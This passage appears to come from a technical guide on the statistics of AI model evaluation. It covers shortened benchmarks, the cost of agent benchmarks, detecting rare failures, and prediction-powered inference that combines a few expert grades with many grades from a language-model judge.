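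Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) outperformed the random sample in both experiments with 50 items. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on every item, then corrects the average using the prediction errors on the randomly chosen items that the model answered. If the predictions are poor, the correction largely removes their effect. For better models, the gain was only about 13% with 50 items and almost nothing with 200.

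Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random sample with twice as many items beats every method, even among similar models. Their averages support this for better models, where the error was 3.1 points with 100 random items and 4.0 points with the best method using 50. The averages don't support it for similar models, where the error was 3.3 points with 100 random items and 2.7 points with the best method using 50.

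Item response theory has a related weakness. Hofmann and colleagues explain that it gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that no earlier model answered correctly, so an adaptive test can't tell which of those items are harder for a model that can solve some of them. Polo and colleagues recommend regularly updating the subset and its parameters with results from newer models. In *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and concluded that no single share of items is safe to remove from every benchmark.

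### Savings on agent tasks

Shorter tests save the most money when each item is expensive to run, as it is for AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and use software tools. In the data Ndzomga (2026) collected for *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, a run on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified typically cost $163, and the most expensive agent cost $32 per task. The typical costs of running one agent on seven benchmarks add up to about $790.

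Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail do little to show which agent is better. This removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, which would cut the cost of a $163 run to about $50 to $90. The agents' rankings stayed largely the same. Even in the hardest test, on agents built with unfamiliar supporting software, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the actual scores were much less reliable. The rule also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and one benchmark, SciCode, had only four.

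Stricter standards require running more of the benchmark. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) asked what share of the tasks an evaluator must run to reach the same conclusion as the full benchmark about which of two agents scores higher. The rule for drawing conclusions could leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided and had to keep each type of wrong conclusion to 5%. It also had to cover every group of tasks, since an agent that leads on one software project may trail on the rest. Under these requirements, 15% of the tasks were enough for AppWorld and 25% for tau-bench, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and 95% was not enough for SWE-bench Lite.

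The two studies are compatible. A ranking can be about 90% right while getting most of the close pairs wrong, and Huang's strictest criterion requires the shorter benchmark to detect even a one-task lead. When Huang required a lead of 5 or 10 points instead, SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks. Short runs are good for discarding weak agents early, but choosing between two close ones may take nearly the whole benchmark.

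### Which costs a shorter test saves

Anchor points, adaptive tests and medium-difficulty filters all rely on earlier models' results on a fully scored test, so every reference answer must already have been written. These methods therefore reduce the cost of running and grading models, but not the cost of writing the test. If running and grading a model on the illustrative test costs $1 per item, using 50 items instead of 500 saves $450 per model. At that rate, it would take more than 1,100 models to save the $500,000 that the test cost to write.

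A new benchmark also has no earlier results to learn from, and collecting them can be expensive. The 242 agent runs in Ndzomga's data cost about $46,000 in total. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) presents a method that works even when earlier models each answered different items, or only a few. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks. Both methods still rely on tests that somebody has written and scored.

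Testing on fewer questions saves expert time only if the evaluator chooses the questions before the experts write the answers. Suppose a company has records of 10,000 tax questions from customers, and answering and checking each one takes two hours of expert time at $100 an hour. Answering all of them would cost $2 million. Answering a random 400 would cost $80,000 and would be enough to estimate the accuracy of a model that gets 80% right to within 3.9 percentage points. The company could also run several models on all 10,000 questions first and commission more answers where the models disagree. Weighting the results to correct for this uneven sampling keeps the estimate unbiased even for models released later, although it may be less precise for them.

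### Rare failures and weak subjects

A sample that measures the average well can miss a serious but rare failure. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 100 items will miss it about 90% of the time. An evaluator needs about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even if 100 items turn up no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

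Choosing items for how well they separate earlier models can make this worse. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* discards items on which the models' results hardly vary. This is sensible for ranking, but it may remove a dangerous request that every earlier model handled safely, and the shortened test could then miss a new model's failure on that request.

Small samples also make it hard to tell which subjects a model is weak in. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 100-question version has fewer than two questions per subject. Even with ten questions on a subject, the margin of error would be roughly ±25 points for a model with 80% accuracy. Measuring every subject to within ±8 points would take about 100 questions each, or 5,700 in all.

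## Combining a few trusted grades with many automated ones

A few hundred trusted grades give an unbiased score with a wide margin of error. An automated grader can score thousands of outputs for little money, but its average may be several points off. Prediction-powered inference uses the trusted grades to correct the automated ones. The trusted grades can come from experts or from a comparison with reference answers, as long as the evaluator chooses at random which outputs receive them.

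### How the correction works

Suppose a model has answered 10,400 questions. An automated grader scores every output, and experts also grade a random 400. The evaluator averages the automated scores over the N = 10,000 outputs that have no trusted grade, then adds the average difference between the two kinds of score on the n = 400 outputs that have both:

estimate = average of s̃ over the N outputs + average of (s − s̃) over the n outputs

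Suppose an automated grader passes 86.8% of 10,000 answers. On another 400 answers that also have trusted grades, it fails 29 right answers and passes 16 wrong ones, so its score there is too low by 13/400, or 3.25 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 86.8 + 3.25 = 90.05%.

This estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is. The first average has an expected value of E[s̃] and the second E[s] − E[s̃], so they add up to E[s], the model's true accuracy. The E[s̃] terms cancel only if both groups of outputs are random samples of the same material. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, call this the assumption that evaluators most often violate, typically by correcting the automated grades of new outputs with trusted grades they collected earlier. The method also doesn't correct errors in the trusted grades, so if 5% of them rest on wrong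 reference answers, the estimate will reflect those errors.

The variance has a part for each average:

variance = Var(s̃)/N + Var(s − s̃)/n

The first part is close to zero when N is large. The second depends on how often the grader is wrong, and it can be larger than Var(s)/n, the variance from using the trusted grades alone. For a model that is right 90% of the time, Var(s) is 0.09, while Var(s − s̃) for this grader is about 0.11. The correction therefore widens the margin of error from ±2.9 points to ±3.3, so the evaluator would have done better to ignore the automated scores.

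A weight λ on the automated scores solves this problem:

estimate = average trusted score + λ × (average of s̃ over the N outputs − average of s̃ over the n outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula again, and setting it to 0 leaves only the trusted grades. The expected value of the bracket is zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(s, s̃) ÷ [(1 + n/N) × Var(s̃)]

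In the example, λ is about 0.39. Suppose the experts passed 358 of the 400 outputs, or 89.5%. The grader passed 345 of the same 400, or 86.25%, which is 0.55 points below its pass rate on the other 10,000. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the estimate rises by 0.39 × 0.55, or about 0.2 points, to 89.7%. The margin of error is now ±2.6 points.

If the automated grader's scores are unrelated to the true ones, the best weight is zero and the automated scores don't make the estimate worse. In practice, the evaluator must estimate the weight from the same few trusted grades, which adds noise. Arawjo therefore pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value when trusted grades are few.

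### The most that automated scores can save

Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit with a sample efficiency factor, which is how many times more trusted grades the evaluator would need to reach the same precision without the automated scores. If ρ is the correlation between true and automated scores, then

sample efficiency factor ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The factor approaches this value as the number of automated scores grows. The researchers proved that, for right-or-wrong scores and random sampling, no other unbiased method using only the two sets of scores can do better.

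Three numbers determine ρ². Let b be the share of the model's answers that are right, p the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and q the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The grader then accepts a share a = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) of all outputs, and

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² ÷ [a(1 − a)]

The grader in the example accepts 92% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time:

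- **Agreement rate:** 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 88.8%
- **Grader bias:** 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.08 = −3.2 points
- **ρ²:** about 0.21
- **Sample efficiency factor:** about 1.27

Even with millions of automated scores, the 400 trusted grades therefore give an estimate about as precise as 508 trusted grades would give alone. If instead the model were right half the time and the grader correctly judged 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, ρ² would be 0.81 and the factor about 5.3. The estimate would then be about as precise as one from 2,100 trusted grades.

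The better grader accounts for only part of this contrast, as the table shows by applying both graders to models of different accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | First grader: agreement | First grader: bias (points) | First grader: factor | 95% grader: factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.0% | +16.0 | 1.43 | 5.26 |
| 70% | 82.4% | +6.4 | 1.46 | 4.58 |
| 90% | 88.8% | −3.2 | 1.27 | 2.53 |
| 99% | 91.7% | −7.5 | 1.04 | 1.17 |

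As the model approaches perfect accuracy, its few mistakes become hard to distinguish from the right answers that the grader wrongly rejects. The first grader agrees with the truth most often on the model that is 99% accurate, but it saves almost no trusted grades there.

Dorner and colleagues' main result covers new models that may be better than the grader. If the agreement rate is at least one half and no higher than the model's accuracy, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. For example, if a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader rejects all ten wrong answers but also ten right ones, the factor is 1.8. If the grader instead rejected five right answers and accepted five wrong ones, it would still make ten mistakes, but the factor would be only 1.25.

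### Why high agreement can mislead

At an agreement rate of r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement, the automated score can be 10 points too high for one model and 10 points too low for another, so only a gap of more than 20 points guarantees the right order. Leading models often differ by a point or two. Dorner and colleagues calculate that ranking them safely would take more than 99% agreement for every model, unless the evaluator knows more about the errors.

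If the bias were the same for every model, it would not change the ranking. But a grader that relies on its own answers tends to mark down models that are more accurate than it is, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose the grader answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the other 30 incorrectly. Model A gets the same 70 right and 10 others, so its true score is 80. Model B gets the 70 right and 20 others, for a true score of 90. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the grader also accepts every wrong answer from A or B. A's graded score is therefore 70 + 20 = 90, B's is 70 + 10 = 80, and a perfect model's would be 70.

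Under these conditions, correcting the scores with trusted grades helps little, because the factor is at most 1.125. With enough trusted grades, though, the ranking is correct.

Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU, as the key for grading the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one but was not a full reversal of it. A simulated grader that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, preserved the ranking almost perfectly. The accuracy of a ranking depends less on how often the grader is wrong than on whether its errors favour some models over others.

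High agreement doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will need fewer trusted grades, either. If a model is right 95% of the time and a grader passes 95% of outputs at random, they agree on 90.5% of outputs and the bias is zero, but ρ² is also zero. The evaluator doesn't know the bias is zero, and finding out takes as many trusted grades as measuring the model's accuracy directly. The average of p and q is a more informative check. It is 50% for this random grader and 76% for the first grader in the table.

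Researchers nevertheless often report high agreement between automated and human scores, then run significance tests on the automated ones. Arawjo's simulations show that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a test is more likely to detect a small consistent bias when the scores contain little noise. In one demonstration, a real automated grader that had reached "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a highly significant but false finding.

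### Savings in practice

In 2018, before current graders existed, Chaganty and colleagues used essentially the same method to correct metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE. According to Dorner and colleagues, the benefit was equivalent to having only about 10% more trusted grades. In later studies with language models as graders, the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

Dorner and colleagues' experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, one model's answers served as the answer key for another's, and the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below 2 even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B, where the theoretical limit need not apply. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between two responses in place of experts, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Graders have improved greatly since then, but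 so have the models they grade, and the limit depends on the gap between the two.

Replacing the grader's yes-or-no grades with the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer raised the factor somewhat for every model tested. The factor slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5.

A safety benchmark gave a typical result in 2026. Merad and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge 568 conversations in which an AI assistant may have created a security risk. Experts had found a risk in 52.5% of them, while the model reported 65.5%, and its correlation with the experts was about 0.59. The researchers then hid all but 100 of the expert labels. Combining those 100 with the automated labels gave an estimate as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels alone would give, depending on the sampling method. Intervals based on the automated labels alone were narrower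 but missed the true rate. A rate near one half favours the combined method, and the same grader would probably reduce the number of expert labels needed by less if the assistant were almost always safe.

Automated scores save fewer human grades when the aim is to compare two systems. The share saved is then the square of the correlation between the human and automated *differences* in score on the same input. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, calculated this share for automated metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation. On English-to-German translations from 2022, the best metric, a version of the trained metric MetricX, saved about 15% of the human grades (a factor of 1.18). BLEU saved about 1%. Across all the metrics, the average correlation with human scores was 0.33 for a single system and 0.23 for the difference between two systems.

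The automated scores in that study still worked much better as a supplement to human scores than as a replacement for them. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a score, were meant to contain the true difference 95% of the time but did so only about 30% of the time. After correction with human scores, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals based on the human scores alone.

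Rankings from user votes have a further complication, because voting sites choose which models to compare based on earlier votes. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extended the method to this case. More precision would be useful, because in October 2026 the top model on the mathematics leaderboard of Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, could have held any rank from 1 to 29. The new method cut costs by up to 53% in experiments with synthetic data. Part of the saving came from comparing cheaper models more often, so it isn't a 53% saving in human votes. The researchers also proved that the site has to keep choosing some comparisons at random unless the grader is perfect.

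### Better sampling or better correction

Automated scores can also improve the choice of outputs for human grading. The evaluator can group outputs with similar automated scores and sample proportionally from each group. In eight comparisons of human preferences by Liu and colleagues, doing this with ten groups cut the mean squared error by 7 to 38%, while correcting an ordinary random sample cut it by 5 to 38%. The two methods use nearly the same information, which is why Liu and colleagues found that correction adds little after proportional sampling.

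Combining grouping with correction can increase the error. When the researchers fitted a separate correction weight in each of the ten groups, the error was 3 to 9% higher than with grouping alone, because each group had too few trusted grades to estimate a weight. Grouping with a weighted average is also simpler to carry out and explain, so it is a good default. Correction is more useful when the trusted grades already exist and the evaluator can no longer choose the sample.

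Giving some groups more than their proportional share is riskier. For one question-answering system, the automated grader rated the outputs in the top group as almost certainly correct, so the allocation rule reduced that group's human grades from 25 to five. Humans accepted only 77% of those outputs, and the error of the overall estimate rose by 72%. The rule reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems. But with 100 human grades per system, the wrong system ranked best 14% of the time under the rule, compared with 10% under proportional sampling.

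### Choosing the number of trusted grades

An evaluator can begin with the number of trusted grades the study would need without any automated scores, n*. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a variance formula that can be solved for the number needed with them. If N is now the total number of outputs with an automated score, then

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) ÷ (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

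With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, the evaluator needs 65 human grades if there are 2,000 automated scores and 93 if there are only 400. However many automated scores there are, n cannot fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. For the grader with a ρ² of 0.21, matching 400 trusted grades takes 329 trusted grades with 2,000 automated scores, and at least 315 with any number of automated scores.

The evaluator needs an estimate of ρ² before the study, from a pilot or from earlier grades of similar outputs. If the estimate is too high, the study will have too few human grades, and an estimate based on an older model's outputs may well be too high for a better model. Arawjo suggests that automated scores are worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 (a factor of 1.67) and that a grader with a ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use.

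Very small samples make the usual tests unreliable. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 trusted grades, a standard test on corrected scores found a nonexistent difference up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with results from randomly flipping the sign of each difference, stayed close to 5%. Merad and colleagues recommend the standard formulas when each group has at least 50 trusted grades and a form of bootstrapping when it has fewer. Arawjo warns against bootstrapping small samples, so collecting at least 50 is safer where the budget allows.

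An evaluator comparing two models should grade their answers to the same questions. Using separate questions more than doubled the variance in the English-to-German data, with or without automated scores, but raised it by only 11 to 16% in the English-to-Chinese data.

A pilot can show which groups need more human grades. Kim calculates that uneven allocation saves up to 13% of the human grades if ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in another, but only about 2% if the values are 0.6 and 0.3. Margins of error can be too narrow when the pilot grades both set the allocation and count towards the result. Liu and colleagues tested rules that reuse pilot grades this way on the 19 question-answering systems, and under the best rule, 95% intervals contained the true value 88 to 94% of the time.

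Once a model is in use, the evaluator may want to retest it every week. If an ordinary confidence interval is used each time to decide whether to raise an alarm, a false alarm is almost certain eventually. Merad and colleagues' software instead calculates bounds that allow for any number of checks, again with about 50 trusted grades per batch.

Each new model needs its own trusted grades because the automated grader's bias can differ between models. If earlier trusted grades were based on reference answers, the evaluator can reuse those reference answers for the new model.

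### Ways past the limit

The factor of two applies only when the grader is no better at grading than the model is at answering. Some answers, such as the solution to an equation, are much easier to check than to find. If the grader makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues' limit rises to 2/ε, so a grader with a quarter as many mistakes could reach a factor of up to 8. In Liu and colleagues' question-answering data, the grader only had to decide whether the cited evidence supported an answer. For one system, sampling by the grader's scores reduced the error to about a third, as much as collecting nearly three times as many human grades would have.

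A grader that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some subjects, so correcting each subject separately can save more trusted grades. The gains have been modest so far. When GPT-4 graded two stronger models on MMLU, the savings factor stayed below 2 in all 57 subjects. Even when Claude graded GPT-4, the weaker model, the factor exceeded 2 in only six subjects.

Separate treatment helps most when an automated grader is informative on some outputs and misleading on others. Suppose its scores rise with true quality on arithmetic questions but fall as quality rises on legal ones. The two effects can cancel out, so that the overall correlation is zero and the scores get no weight. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose using the automated scores only where they are informative. They use the trusted grades to estimate where that is, so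 the method needs enough trusted grades to do this.

Giving the grader a reference answer raises ρ² far more. For yes-or-no verdicts, the correlation is at least as high as kappa when kappa is positive. In the solar cell study, Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.982 when it was given reference answers, so ρ² was at least 0.96 and the factor was at least 28. Without reference answers, the factor was about 1.4. But a grader that uses reference answers needs one for every item it scores.

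If the company with 10,000 tax questions has the same model and grader as in the first example, scoring every question automatically without references reduces the number of reference answers it needs from 400 to 318. This saves $16,400 of the $80,000 that 400 references would cost. Giving the grader a reference for every question would cost $2 million.

Reference answers are the better choice when a test has fewer items and many models will take it. The illustrative 500-item test already has reference answers. If a grader used them as well as Opus 5.5 did in the solar cell study, Kim's formula implies that experts would need to grade only about 63 outputs per model to match the precision of 400 expert grades. However, the grader would disagree with the experts so rarely that a sample of 63 might contain no disagreements, which would make the calculated margin of error too small.
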